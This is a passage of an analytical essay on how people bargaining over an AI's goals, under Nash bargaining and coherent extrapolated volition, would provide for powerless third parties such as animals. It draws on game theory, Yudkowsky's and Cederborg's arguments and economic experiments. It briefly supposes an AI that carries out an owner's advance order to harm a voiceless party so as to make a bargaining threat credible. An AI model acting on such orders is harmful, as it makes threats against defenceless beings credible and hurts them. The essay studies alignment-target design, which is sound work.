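Acting separately, everyone spends $400 on comforts, the rest on their private project, and nothing on the shared one. A single ruler who owned all $100 trillion would also give the shared project nothing. But if everyone agrees to give together, each dollar a person gives up brings $10 billion to the shared project, which that person values twice as much as a dollar for their private project. The shared project then gets $99 trillion, and people cut their spending on comforts to $100 each. With four billion people instead of ten billion, the shared project would have got nothing.

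Forethought concludes that power should be spread widely, among thousands or perhaps billions of people, as long as they can coordinate. If they can't, spreading it may do harm. When people's private wants have diminishing returns, a single rich ruler can satisfy his own and have plenty left over, but if the same wealth is divided among many people, most of it goes to their private wants. In the Cobb-Douglas example, a lone decision-maker with a care parameter of 0.2 would give away 20% of the total wealth, while a hundred people like him, sharing that wealth and giving separately, would give away 0.25%. The strongest results depend on people valuing additional resources as much as the first ones, and Forethought says it is very unsure what preferences people will have in the future.

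### Voting for cage-free eggs and buying the others

In *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk describes how about 64% of California's voters supported Proposition 2 in 2008, although they routinely bought eggs produced in the way it outlawed. NC State (2022) compares Californians' willingness to ban the sale of eggs from caged hens with store scanner data, in which only 14% of the eggs they consumed were cage-free. Economists call this difference between voting and shopping the vote-buy gap. It looks like the behaviour of Christiano's nobles, since a shopper who chooses cage-free eggs pays more to help a hen or two, while a voter agrees to pay more if everyone else does and helps millions.

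There are less flattering explanations for the gap between how people vote and how they shop. In Lusk's survey for *Why don't people vote like they shop*, 27% of respondents suggested that shoppers did not know what they were buying, and 14% mentioned the price. Scanner data from San Francisco and Oakland give some support to the first explanation. In *The effect of proposition 2 on the demand for eggs in California*, Lusk (2010) found that demand for cage-free and organic eggs rose in the months before the vote and in response to articles about it.

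Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, tested several explanations for the gap with real food and money. Participants could buy a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper one made with eggs from caged hens, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted, in groups of about five or about fifty, on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for their group. If the ban passed, they chose again from the remaining options. In the control treatment, about 80% of the people who had chosen the caged-egg cookie voted to ban it, so the gap can't come only from vegans who vote but never buy eggs. The gap also remained when the researchers told participants plainly which eggs each cookie contained. The share voting for the ban was still 15 to 20 percentage points above the share of purchases that were cage-free.

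Varying the group size tested the moral public goods explanation. If people vote for a ban because it binds others too, a ban on fifty people should attract more support than a ban on five. Instead, the gap between how people voted and how they shopped was larger in the small groups. Where some 80% of cage-egg buyers already voted for the ban, support had little room to rise in a larger group, but that cannot explain why the gap shrank. Lusk concluded that the gap is real and still lacks a good explanation. One remaining possibility is that people have more public-minded preferences when they vote than when they shop.

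Supporting the ban also cost voters less than agreeing to a smaller share would cost a bargainer, because voters could avoid the higher price by not buying. Between 22% and 43% of the people who had bought a cookie, depending on the treatment, bought none once only the more expensive ones were left.

A survey points to a smaller effect. Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk (2019), in *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, asked more than 3,500 people about hypothetical causes that they could support through a donation, government action, or both. Most chose a combination. According to *Putting Your Money Where Your Political Mouth Is*, a press release from the AAEA, an association of agricultural economists, 10% to 25% of Americans approve of public action for a cause but would not donate to it themselves. This minority most closely resembles Christiano's nobles. Foreign aid fits Christiano's argument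 less well. On his argument, large countries would give a bigger share of their income than small ones, because their own giving does more to change world poverty, but the most generous countries by this measure include Norway, Luxembourg and Sweden.

### Leaving something for the next group

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues studied people who could help only those who came after them. Each generation of five players had a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If they took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next generation. If they took more, every later generation got nothing. After each generation, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Later generations could not reward or punish earlier ones, so a selfish player would always take 20.

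When players decided separately, 68% took no more than the fair share of 10 units. But only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation had been preserved. Two were left in the third generation and none in the fourth. In most groups, a minority of greedy players had exhausted the pool.

The researchers then had each group vote, and every player received the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived in every generation. Voting still worked fairly well when preserving the pool was harder. When the amount a group could safely take was 10 units lower, a pool's chance of survival fell by about 15 percentage points. Making a further generation less likely had a smaller effect.

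Voting helped in two ways. First, a majority could have preserved most pools even if no one had changed their choice. If 68% of players take a fair share and groups of five form at random, all five members will take a fair share in only about 15% of groups, but at least three will in about 81%. Second, people proposed taking less when they knew that the result would bind everyone, and the fraction choosing a fair share rose to 88%. At that rate, about 99% of groups have a fair-minded majority. Hauser and colleagues attribute the rise to people who are willing to hold back if others do.

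It mattered a great deal that the vote bound everyone. In another version, three of the five players had to follow a vote among themselves and the other two could take what they liked. The researchers simulated longer games by drawing repeatedly on the players' decisions. After 15 generations, 84% of pools had survived when the vote bound all five players and 1.5% when it bound only three.

The experiment supports the idea that many people will make a sacrifice for parties who have no say if others must make it too. It is weaker evidence about a Nash bargain, because the majority did not need the selfish players' consent. If two selfish players had a veto, they would not accept 10 units each when they could take 20 each by refusing. The other three could still save the pool, but only by giving those two 20 units each and dividing the remaining 10 among themselves.

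### Agreements that people can stay out of

Kolstad's paper concerns agreements that bind only those who choose to join, as many real agreements do, such as climate treaties. In its standard case, each person keeps whatever she does not give and receives a fixed return on everything that anyone gives. This is additive care, with α as the return. People first decide whether to join, and the members then choose what is best for them as a group.

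Suppose 100 people with α = 0.3 each have 0.01. A group of four gains by giving everything it has to the voiceless party, because the total of 0.04 is worth 0.012 to each member. If one member leaves, giving would be worth only 0.009 to each of the other three, so they stop, and the one who left is worse off. A fifth person won't join, because she does better by keeping her 0.01 and still benefiting from what the four give. The group therefore stays at four, which is 1/α rounded up. The voiceless party gets 0.04, and the other 96 people give nothing, although they care about it just as much. If all 100 had bargained together, the voiceless party would have received everything.

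Stronger care makes this worse. With α = 0.6 two members are enough, so the voiceless party gets 0.02. Kolstad prefers to treat this number of members as the smallest group that can work, since real agreements also use penalties and incentives to keep more members in. On that reading, social preferences help because they let a smaller group work. People with these preferences put some weight on the worst-off person's payoff and on the total, as well as on their own payoff. Kolstad used data from an experiment in which groups of four divided points between themselves and a common fund, and estimated that players put about three quarters of the weight on their own payoff. With a return of 0.4 on each point given, the smallest workable group falls from three people to two. With a return of 0.65 it falls from two to one, so most people would give without any agreement.

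Wealth differences can also break such groups apart. A member whose leaving would end the agreement stays only if her share of the group's wealth is below α. In the group of four, equal members each have 25% of the wealth, but a member with more than 30% would do better to leave. Kolstad shows that the gains from cooperation are large enough for the members to compensate one another and remove the incentive to leave.

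A Nash bargain avoids this kind of free-riding because it needs everyone's consent, so every bargainer is in the position of the four members whose departure would end the group. But Forethought points out that if a contract requires every carer to sign, one irrational refusal, or one mistake about what somebody wants, leaves the good with no funding. Requiring only 90% of signatures brings free-riding back, because people hope that enough others will sign. In Forethought's example, 1,000 people each value a dollar for the shared project at one cent. If 900 of them each paid a dollar, each would get $9 worth of benefit, yet the contract goes through only about a third of the time. People might also alter themselves to stop caring, so that nobody would ask them to pay. Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax people for goods they vote for.

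When an AI's owners bargain over its goals, they may agree on a provision for the voiceless party that the AI carries out, and then no one can withdraw afterwards. If the agreement only gives each owner a share to use as he likes, the voiceless party depends on separate gifts, and the voiceless party's share could fall from 0.2 to 0.0025.

Forethought considers one way to avoid free-riding without enforcement. If the universe contains enormous numbers of other decision-makers who reason much as you do, your choice is evidence of what they choose, even though it can't affect what they do. So if you give to something you all value, you can expect that many of them do too. On this view, free-riding makes no sense, because it would be evidence that the others are also free-riding. The argument works only for people who accept that such evidence is a reason to act, a disputed position in decision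 theory.

### When people care about different voiceless parties

Pooling also requires the bargainers to care about the same thing. Suppose each of the 100 bargainers with a care parameter of 0.2 cares about a different voiceless party. The exponents in the Nash product then give each voiceless party 0.002, the same amount that the one bargainer who cares about it would have given alone. Together, the voiceless parties still receive 0.2. With additive care at α = 0.6, they receive nothing, because no two bargainers want to fund the same party.

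People with partly shared concerns may pool in smaller groups. Forethought's example is a nationalist who values benefits to his nation 100 times as much as benefits to everyone, so he gains ten times as much from an agreement with a billion compatriots as from one with all ten billion people. The rest of the world is then like a party with no bargaining power and fewer people who care about it. Pooling can also fund things that harm those affected. If enough people want wrongdoers to suffer, each needs to want it only a little for the group to fund it, and Forethought mentions excessive punishment as something people might coordinate on.

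People may not agree enough, even though they already agree about so much, including the value of health, wealth and freedom. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that these things are useful for almost any purpose. Two people can both want a healthier and richer world while disagreeing about what it is for. The same could happen with animals. One person who objects to cages may want hens to have more space on farms, while another may want there to be no farms. Both would vote to ban cages, but after that they might have no shared goal.

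## Who pays for the protection, and how care can be exploited

Protecting a party without bargaining power uses up resources that the bargainers could have kept. In the two-person example with care parameters of 0.2 and 0, all of the protection came out of A's share, leaving A with 0.4 and B with 0.5. Yudkowsky expects people who care about animals to give up resources in much the same way under coherent extrapolated volition, and he thinks this is fair.

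### Yudkowsky's three replies

CEV extrapolates the wishes of living humans. Some people have asked why it should not also extrapolate the wishes of all mammals, and Yudkowsky gives three replies on Arbital.

One objection to giving animals a say from the start is that the person who asks for it may be wrong that they matter. If she is right, most people would come to agree once they knew more and had thought longer, and the AI would then protect animals on humanity's behalf. If she is wrong, giving animals a say could make her mistake permanent.

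Another is that she might not like what the animals turned out to want. A person can care about a boar's welfare without wanting the boar to help decide the future of the Earth, and nobody knows what a boar would want if it knew more and thought faster. Yudkowsky imagines the animals outvoting the humans and choosing to become god-emperors who rule over other, suffering animals.

His remaining reply is about fairness. Other people may not care about animals even after reflection, and humans need a way to settle the matter without fighting over who controls the AI. In something like the parliamentary model, everyone has a share of influence, and she can use some of hers to protect animals. She may think it more just for the programmers to build the protection in at the start, which would leave her influence free for other things. But they would then be taking her side against people who disagree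 with her, and Yudkowsky sees no particular reason why they should. He assumes that animals will be safe if a minority strongly wants that and the rest don't care. As he sees it, the dispute is about whether the minority should have to "expend some negotiating strength" to protect them.

Yudkowsky puts the most weight on fairness because the AI's builders could use the other replies, taken alone, to justify leaving out the rest of humanity. They could argue that if it is right to consult everyone, their own improved wishes will lead the AI to do so, and that if other people's wishes contain some horror, the builders will be glad they waited. The objection is that other people can support, tolerate or oppose the project, and would be angry at builders who ignored them. Nonhuman mammals can do none of this, so Yudkowsky's case for leaving animals out ultimately rests on their lack of power,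 which is also why hens had no place in Critch's jointly owned machine.

The reply about error also depends on a particular view of ethics. Yudkowsky holds that what is right, for a given speaker, is what that person would want after this kind of improvement. If so, humanity's improved wishes could hardly be wrong about animals in any sense that matters to us. But if a pig's pain matters whatever humans would conclude about it, two mistakes are possible. Humans could give weight to beings that have no moral claim, or give none to beings that have one. Leaving animals out can make the second mistake just as permanent as including them can make the first.

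The worry about god-emperors is a good reason not to give animals a vote on everything. It is a weaker objection to a fixed minimum standard of treatment, or to a trustee who may speak only about animals' welfare.

### Whether everyone should pay

The opposing view is that if the hen has a claim not to suffer, everyone who could spare her the suffering has a duty to do so, whether they like hens or not. Regan complained that a contract among self-interested people turns our duties regarding a child into duties to her parents. Charging only those who care about the hen makes a similar mistake, because it treats the hen's safety as a service to A, who must pay for it like anything else she wants.

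We share the cost of protecting children instead of charging only the people who care about them most. A town pays its police out of taxes on everyone, including people who have no children or dislike them. Nobody proposes that parents alone should pay to prevent kidnappings on the grounds that they would be the most upset.

Taking the voiceless party's share only from those who care about it also rewards indifference. A and B have equal claims and differ only in that A cares about the voiceless party, yet B ends up with a quarter more than A. If they are dividing influence over the future, the people most willing to use it for the voiceless will have less left for everything else, including the next negotiation.

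Yudkowsky's side answers that A is not worse off by her own standards, since she prefers keeping 0.4 and giving away 0.1 to keeping the whole 0.5. If B wants a telescope, he has to buy it out of his own share, and nobody calls that a penalty for loving astronomy. The disagreement is therefore about whether protecting a hen is more like buying a telescope or more like not stealing one, which people expect even of those who are indifferent to theft.

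The programmers can't decide who should pay without deciding whether hens have claims, and humans disagree about this. People who believe that rivers or embryos have claims could equally ask for everyone to be charged, which is a serious difficulty for the view that everyone should pay. But charging only those who care isn't neutral either, because it is the right policy only if hens have no claim of their own.

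Under Yudkowsky's CEV, young children and members of tribes that have never heard of AI get the same weight as anybody else, even though they can neither help nor obstruct the project. Including them reduces the weight of everyone who can. Arbital gives four reasons for including them: ignoring them would be unkind, they will live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and "everyone alive" is a simple boundary. The first two reasons also apply to many animals. The third protects people only indirectly, through their relatives, so the case for including infants but not pigs rests mostly on simplicity.

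Yudkowsky thinks that simplicity matters because "everyone alive" is a Schelling point, a choice that people settle on because each expects the others to do the same. A commenter, in remarks published with the article, doubts this. A rich person might propose weighting people by their current influence, an old-fashioned person might include all humans who ever lived, and a mother of many children might include future generations. The commenter argues that if the purpose is to avoid conflict, the obvious approach is to give each person just enough influence to stop them from opposing the project. Equal weights don't do this, since they take a great deal of influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator. If the commenter is right, only other people's care would give infants and remote tribes a more secure place than animals.

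Even if everyone accepted a common duty, the bargain could shift the burden back to A. Suppose the law requires A and B to give the voiceless party at least 0.1. They would have done so anyway, so by contraction independence A still keeps 0.4 and B still keeps 0.5. If the law requires 0.2, the Nash solution gives A 0.356 and B 0.444, so A contributes 0.144 of the 0.2 and B contributes 0.056. To make them contribute equally, someone has to set the voiceless party's share aside first and then divide the rest as if A did not care.

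The result is different for additive care with α below 1. If the voiceless party is entitled to 0.1 whether or not A and B reach an agreement, A's concern for it has no effect on the talks, and A and B each give up 0.05. But if the voiceless party gets the 0.1 only when they agree, A has more to lose than B if the talks fail. With α = 0.5, A keeps 0.425 and B keeps 0.475.

### Paying to prevent harm

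A has even more to lose if a breakdown in talks would harm the voiceless party. The earlier model excluded this case by giving everyone zero when talks failed. Suppose instead that A and B are dividing one unit between themselves, and that a breakdown would do the voiceless party an amount of harm h. A minds each unit of that harm as much as losing α units of her own, and B does not mind it at all.

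If A gets x, her gain from agreeing is x + αh, because she receives x and also avoids a harm that is worth αh to her. B's gain is 1 − x. The Nash solution maximizes (x + αh) × (1 − x), which happens when the two gains are equal, so

x = (1 − αh) / 2

With α = 0.5 and h = 0.4, A's share falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and B's rises to 0.6. The voiceless party avoids the harm but receives nothing else, and the 0.1 that A gave up for its sake goes to B.

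How much A loses depends on how much she minds the harm, not on what B would give up to prevent it. In this example B gains nothing from the harm and would give up nothing by avoiding it. So even if Arbital is right that a small minority can keep animals safe, the minority may have to give up a lot to do so. If the animals would suffer without a deal, people who are indifferent to them can demand concessions in return for agreeing to one.

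B can benefit from the other side's care without resorting to blackmail. If Critch's two nations fail to agree on a shared AI, the resulting arms race makes an accident more likely. A nation that worries about how an accident would affect people in other countries or later generations has more to fear from failure than one that worries only about itself. It will accept worse terms even if the other nation never mentions those people.

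People have been paid to stop harming others. When the British Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire, it awarded £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

A's loss depends on how much more she cares than B. If B minds the harm as much as she does, both have the same amount to lose and they split the unit equally. If α_A and α_B are the rates at which they mind, A's share is (1 − (α_A − α_B)h)/2. The loss also grows with the number of indifferent bargainers. Among n bargainers of whom only A cares, she loses αh × (n − 1)/n, as long as her equal share is at least that large. If αh is 0.1 and she has one indifferent partner, she loses 0.05 and keeps 0.45. With nine indifferent partners she loses 0.09 and keeps 0.01, while the others get 0.11 each. Each of the nine could block the agreement, and each gets an extra 0.01 for not doing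 so.

If B can choose how much harm a breakdown will cause, he has a reason to make it worse. If carrying out the threat would cost him c, A's share becomes (1 + c − αh)/2, so the threat helps him only if A minds the harm more than B minds the cost. A may also doubt that B would go through with it, because B gains nothing from hurting anyone once the talks have failed. An AI that carries out its owner's instructions could remove that doubt, because B could order the harm in advance and give up the ability to cancel it.

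A avoids this loss if the voiceless party is protected whether or not the talks succeed. If a law or an earlier treaty guarantees that nobody will harm the voiceless party after a breakdown, then h is zero and A gets half. The guarantee may also help the voiceless party, since A then has more to give it.

### Altruists, spiteful people and people with principles

Economists have studied what bargainers lose by being kind mainly in cases where the two bargainers care about each other. *Bargaining Game with Altruistic and Spiteful Preferences* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2020) adds altruism and spite to Ariel Rubinstein's model, in which two players take turns making offers and both lose by delay. A player gets a smaller share the more altruistic he is and a larger share the more altruistic his opponent is, while spite has the opposite effects. When the model is translated into a Nash bargain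 with unequal power, a player's altruism reduces his bargaining power.

The ordinary Nash solution gives the same pattern. Suppose B is selfish and A values each unit B gets at 0.2 of a unit for herself. A then gets 0.375 of the total. If she instead dislikes each unit B gets by the same amount, she gets 0.583. The kind A gets less because she would prefer a deal to no deal even if she received nothing. The spiteful A would reject any share below a sixth, because B's gain would then bother her more than her own share pleased her.

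Someone who is kind to a bargaining partner at least benefits a person they care about. In the threat example, A pays B, whom A does not care about, for the sake of a party who receives none of the payment.

In the model by Feng and colleagues, a player's attitude also depends on how he feels the other is treating him. A warmer attitude towards the opponent raises the share of the player who is by nature more altruistic and lowers the share of the one who is less so. Kindness can also benefit a bargainer when people choose their partners, because someone who asks for less is a more attractive ally. A person whose consent is indispensable gets no such benefit, because the others have to include her anyway.

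Some kinds of morality may also make people harder to exploit. *Moral Preferences in Bargaining* (Juan-Bartroli and Karagözoğlu, 2024) analyses a game in which two people each demand part of a dollar at the same time. If the demands add up to no more than a dollar, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Some players, partly guided by a rule inspired by Kant, give a weight κ between 0 and 1 to what would happen if the other person made the same demand as they did.

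Suppose a moral player with κ = 0.4 expects a selfish one to demand 0.8. She can accept the remaining 0.2, or she can demand half and leave both with nothing. Demanding half is still worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to her, because everybody would get half if everybody demanded it, so she is only just willing to accept. If the selfish player demands more than 0.8, she refuses. A player with κ = 0.8 refuses to take less than 0.4, and one with κ = 1 insists on half. The selfish player's best possible result therefore gets worse as the other player becomes more moral.

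A carer could adopt a similar principle about threats and refuse any agreement whose terms are worse because B is prepared to let the voiceless party suffer. If B believes her, he does better by accepting an equal split than by getting nothing. If he doesn't, her refusal loses her the whole deal and brings about the harm she wanted to prevent, so her care for the voiceless party makes the principle hard to keep.

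### The incentive to hide care

Since care can weaken a bargainer, she may want to conceal it. In the threat example, if B thought A was selfish, he would see no advantage in the threat and would agree to an equal split. The voiceless party would still be safe, and A would get 0.5 instead of 0.4, so the concealment would hurt only B.

Concealment makes no difference if A is the only one who cares and failure to agree harms nobody, because the honest bargain already gives the same result as an equal split followed by her gift.

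Pretending not to care does damage when many people care and need to pool what they give. Take the 100 bargainers who each have a care parameter of 0.2. If all of them are honest, the voiceless party gets 0.2 and each bargainer keeps 0.008. If one pretends not to care, she keeps 0.01 and the voiceless party's share falls only to 0.198. Her utility, which includes her sympathy for the voiceless party, rises by about 19%. Everyone else has the same incentive, and if they all pretend, they divide the whole unit among themselves and then give separately, which leaves the voiceless party with 0.0025. Requiring everyone's consent doesn't prevent this, because it stops a bargainer from leaving the agreement but not from lying about what she wants.

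Juan-Bartroli and Karagözoğlu also consider players who do not know how moral their opponent is. In this version of their game, no equilibrium gives the more moral type more than half. Selfish players can get more than half, but only if the moral players are not too moral and there are enough of them. When two selfish players who demand more than half meet, both get nothing, so demanding that much benefits them only if they seldom meet.

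Bargainers also have some reason to reveal that they care. Levine, in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (1998), assumes that the weight people put on an opponent's income is private and depends partly on how much weight they believe the opponent puts on theirs, so people treat someone better if they think that person is kind. He estimated how altruism and spite vary across the population from simple bargaining experiments, and the estimates also did reasonably well at explaining contributions in some public goods games. But his players care about each other's money, whereas a bargainer who reveals concern for hens mostly tells a ruthless opponent what to threaten.

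Bargainers would find it harder to hide their care for others under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which the AI works out what people would want instead of asking them. Governments or companies negotiating over an AI's goals could easily bluff about how much they care.

### When a bargainer wants a group to suffer

The Nash solution doesn't require a bargainer's interest in a third party to be friendly. In the Cobb-Douglas model, w was the amount of resources used to help the voiceless party, but it could equally be the amount used to torment it. If one bargainer has a parameter of 0.2 for tormenting it and the other doesn't care either way, they would use a tenth of all resources for that. One such bargainer among 100, with the rest indifferent, would secure 0.002 of the total.

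As with help, the share of resources spent on harm does not depend on how much those resources accomplish. If hurting is easier than helping, a small share spent on harm could outweigh a larger share spent on help.

A bargainer who is hostile to the voiceless party can also block another bargainer's gift to it. Suppose A values a unit for the voiceless party as much as 1.2 units for herself. If B were selfish, she would give the party her entire half. Now suppose that each unit the party gets is as bad for B as losing 0.3 of a unit himself. To give the party one unit without making B worse off, A has to give up 1.3 units, one for the party and 0.3 to compensate B, but she values the gift at only 1.2. The Nash solution therefore gives A and B half each and the voiceless party nothing, even though A cares more about the party than about herself. This holds only if the agreement governs what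 A may do with her half, since otherwise she can still give it all to the party.

Suppose one bargainer would mildly enjoy seeing a group suffer, the others are indifferent, and nobody has to give anything up for it. Pareto optimality then requires the harm, because it would make one bargainer better off and none worse off. The same axiom guarantees a party without bargaining power any protection that at least one bargainer slightly wants, as long as nobody objects or has to give anything up. The optimistic argument about animals in a very rich world relies on protection requiring almost no sacrifice, but cruelty would require almost none in such a world either.

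### Fanatics in a parliament of delegates

The independent writer Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed how badly this could go in the parliamentary version of CEV. In that version, a delegate represents each person's extrapolated wishes, and the delegates negotiate and then vote on what the AI should do. They have to negotiate as though the AI would pick the winner by a lottery in which each vote had an equal chance, although no lottery takes place. This rule gives even a small minority something to trade, because otherwise a bare majority could do anything it liked to everyone else.

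Cederborg imagines a tiny number of fanatics who believe that everybody else is a heretic and deserves to suffer as much as possible. They want the suffering itself and are not bluffing to get something else. If nobody makes them an offer, their delegates will vote for the worst punishment the AI can devise. The other delegates must treat this as a real risk, however small, and can remove it only by offering the fanatics a lesser punishment that everyone votes for. This lesser punishment can itself be appalling, because a very capable AI could always think of something far worse.

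Yudkowsky accepted the criticism and restated it on Arbital with simpler numbers. In his example, 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. An ordinary person's expected value from the lottery is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1% can therefore demand all the world's resources in return for not hurting anyone. Yudkowsky concluded that delegates should not negotiate from an imaginary lottery, and added that anyone who could miss this problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

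The lottery serves as a disagreement point, and the heretics are in the same position as A when she faced a threat to someone she cared about. They make concessions to avoid what would happen without a deal. If everyone gets nothing when the talks fail, the fanatics lose this leverage over the other bargainers, though their hostile wish still carries some weight. Heretics who take part in a Nash bargain can also refuse any agreement that makes them worse off than no deal. If the heretics had no voice in the bargain, only bargainers who cared what happened to them could refuse on their behalf.

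Like the lottery, the Condorcet criterion can give hostile people power. Under this voting rule, any option that would beat every other in a two-way vote must win. Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) considers an AI that follows it. If a united 51% think it would be sort of nice to hurt the other 49% as much as possible, the AI does so, however mild the wish and however strongly the 49% object. Cederborg notes that the criterion was meant for choosing officials whose powers a constitution limits, where this would not be such a problem.

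One reader who praised the 2023 post pointed out that the same problem arises with five people, cake and spanking if one of the five is a sadist. The reader also doubted that a real superintelligent AI would have goals as tidy as those in the thought experiment. That is a fair objection to the example as a forecast, but Cederborg is concerned with what goal a group should deliberately choose for an AI, and people do propose goals that tidy.

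### Excluding hostile preferences

The natural response is to refuse to count such wishes. Cederborg proposes that the AI count a preference about any individual whose wishes it extrapolates only if the preference amounts to concern for that person's well-being, or if that person approves of its being counted. The fanatics' delegates could then no longer threaten the heretics with the worst punishment, so the heretics would not need to accept a lesser one.

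The rule keeps a bargainer's kind preferences about other parties and discards the cruel ones. Laundering removes all preferences about what happens to others, including the care that protects parties without bargaining power. But the rule requires someone to decide which preferences are kind. A fanatic may sincerely believe that pain will save a heretic's soul, and would describe his wish to hurt her as concern for her well-being. People who think wild animals are better off in zoos and people who think the opposite are both concerned about the animals. Cederborg expects that any common-sense reading of the terms would stop the fanatics, which seems right for his example but less clear for milder cases.

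The rule would also exclude wishes that many people think legitimate. A woman who wants the man who attacked her to go to prison is probably not thinking of his well-being, and he is unlikely to approve. The AI would ignore her wish unless she could restate it as one about other people's safety.

Animals gain nothing from the rule as it stands, because it covers only the individuals whose wishes the AI extrapolates. The part about well-being would be easy to extend to animals, but the part about approval would not, since a hen can't consent. Under the extended rule, the AI would ignore someone's wish to see hens suffer for its own sake. It would still count a wish for cheap eggs, which on its face isn't about hens but has caused them more suffering than sadism has.

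Yudkowsky's safeguard on Arbital excludes certain people's wishes altogether. He considers a case where 90% of humanity would, even after reflection, endorse a world where it was acceptable to create artificial people and hurt them. The AI would first work out everyone's combined wishes, then check the result against the extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the project. If the result failed that check, the AI would start again, leaving out any part of anyone's extrapolated wishes that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. It would then repeat the check and shut down if the new result also failed. Yudkowsky argues that a person who thinks it acceptable to act without regard for others has no grounds to complain when others leave him out.

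This arrangement makes artificial people depend on the contributors' care instead of everyone's, which is an improvement only if the contributors are kinder than the rest. It is also in tension with his refusal in 2004 to rule out such outcomes in advance, although he limits the contributors to a yes or no so that they can't shape the result in detail.

Cederborg draws a much broader conclusion from the example of the fanatics. He argues that Steve should oppose building any AI that does what a group wants, because billions of other people will decide which preferences about Steve it adopts. This is too strong for a Nash bargain that requires Steve's agreement, because he can refuse, but it accurately describes the position of anyone who is not one of the bargainers.

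Excluding a preference is also harder when its holder is one of the bargainers. The makers of an AI can ignore a fanatic whose help they don't need. But a government that wanted some minority persecuted could refuse to join a shared project that ignored this wish, and the other governments would have to offer it something else or do without its help.

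## What people give a powerless third party in experiments and in households

The care parameters in the examples so far were made up. Economists have studied how much people give up for others by asking volunteers to divide real money among themselves and a third person who has no say. Families also provide evidence, because parents decide how much of the household's money goes to children who cannot bargain for it.

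### A silent player in the ultimatum game

In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who wanted only money would accept any positive offer, but people often turn down small ones. *Tests of Difference Aversion to Explain Anomalies in Simple Bargaining Games* (Kagel and Wolfe, 2000) describes an American experiment with $10 in which responders refused offers of 30% or less at least half the time.

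In *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining* (1993, final version 1998), Güth and van Damme added a third player, who made no decisions, to the ultimatum game. At Tilburg in the Netherlands, 216 students played in groups of three, with new partners in each of nine rounds. The proposer divided 120 points, worth 12 guilders, among the three players and had to give each at least 5 points. If the responder refused, all three got nothing. The third players checked everyone else's earnings. Before deciding, the responder saw the whole proposal, only her own share, or only the third player's share.

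According to Schwaninger's review of the experiment, most groups agreed on an even three-way split in the early rounds. Proposers then learned to use their advantage and kept more. When responders could see the whole proposal, later proposals gave them about 40 points on average and the third player about 10, which left about 70 for the proposer. When responders saw only their own share, they still got about a third, but the third player's share fell close to the minimum of 5. When responders saw only the third player's share, they got less than the third player, who got at least about as much as under full information.

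Proposers were generous to whichever player's share the responder could check. Güth and van Damme concluded that proposers did not care about fairness themselves and gave only to avoid a refusal. The rules did not allow a share below 5 points, so we can't tell whether proposers would otherwise have left the third player with nothing.

Responders did not defend the third player either. They refused 39 of 540 proposals, including 23 when they could see only her share. They turned down some proposals that gave her little and some that gave her a lot, apparently because they took her share as a clue to their own. Güth and van Damme found no refusal that they could attribute to her low share.

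This is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks. Refusing an offer also took away the third player's share, so a responder could punish the proposer by refusing but could not help the third player. Caring about the third player was a reason to accept, much as A's care made her more willing to agree when a breakdown in talks would harm the voiceless party.

Kagel and Wolfe varied what a bystander received when an offer was refused. In their game, a proposer divided $15 among herself and two other players, and a random draw decided which of the two would accept or refuse. If that player refused, she and the proposer got nothing, but the other recipient got a consolation prize of $0, $1, $3 or $12, depending on the session. Responders refused 21% of offers when there was no prize. When the prize was $12, refusing nearly all offers would have left the responder further behind than accepting,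 and responders refused 20% of those offers. The responder's own share mattered far more. Over all sessions, responders refused 80% of offers that gave them less than $2.50 and 12% of the rest.

The prize is an ambiguous test of care. Because the other recipient gains when a responder refuses, a kind responder has more reason to refuse and an envious one has less, so the two effects might cancel out. Kagel and Wolfe also tried making a refusal cost the other recipient money. Responders who cared about that person should then have refused less often, but the loss had no effect on refusals. Kagel and Wolfe suggest that responders were mainly punishing proposers who had treated them badly. If so, some were willing to do this even when a bystander lost money.

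Both games give one player a big advantage by letting them make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The Nash solution describes two people with equal standing who can bargain until they agree, so it needs a different test.

### Two bargainers and a bystander in Vienna

Schwaninger ran an experiment to accompany his analysis of the 72-point problem. In March 2018, 144 students in Vienna took part in six sessions of 24. In each session, 16 students were bargainers throughout and the other eight had no say. Two bargainers had two minutes to divide 72 points among themselves and a passive student. They could send as many numerical offers as they liked but could not talk or write to each other. If they ran out of time, all three got nothing.

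Schwaninger paid the students for three of the 20 rounds, drawn at random, and 72 points were worth about €10. The results come from the last 15 rounds, in which every bargainer met each of the other bargainers in the session exactly once. This makes it possible to see how the same person behaved with different partners.

The bargainers reached agreement in 703 of 720 negotiations. They gave the third person something in 456 of these agreements (65%) and nothing in the rest. Her average share was about 15% of the points, but few agreements were close to that average. She got exactly a third in 24% of agreements and exactly a sixth in 10%, and she almost never got more than a third.

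The prediction for two selfish bargainers, 36 points each and nothing for the third person, was therefore wrong about two times out of three. The prediction for two bargainers who care is harder to judge without knowing how much each would have given alone, so Schwaninger also had each student divide 72 points between themselves and two others who had no say. Half did this before the bargaining and half afterwards, and the order did not significantly affect the agreements.

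When students decided alone, they gave each of the other two an average of 17.2%, and most of them either kept everything or split the points evenly. The average-care formula would predict the same average in the bargaining. Students gave slightly less there, 15%, and the difference is statistically significant, but the formula still predicts the overall average fairly well.

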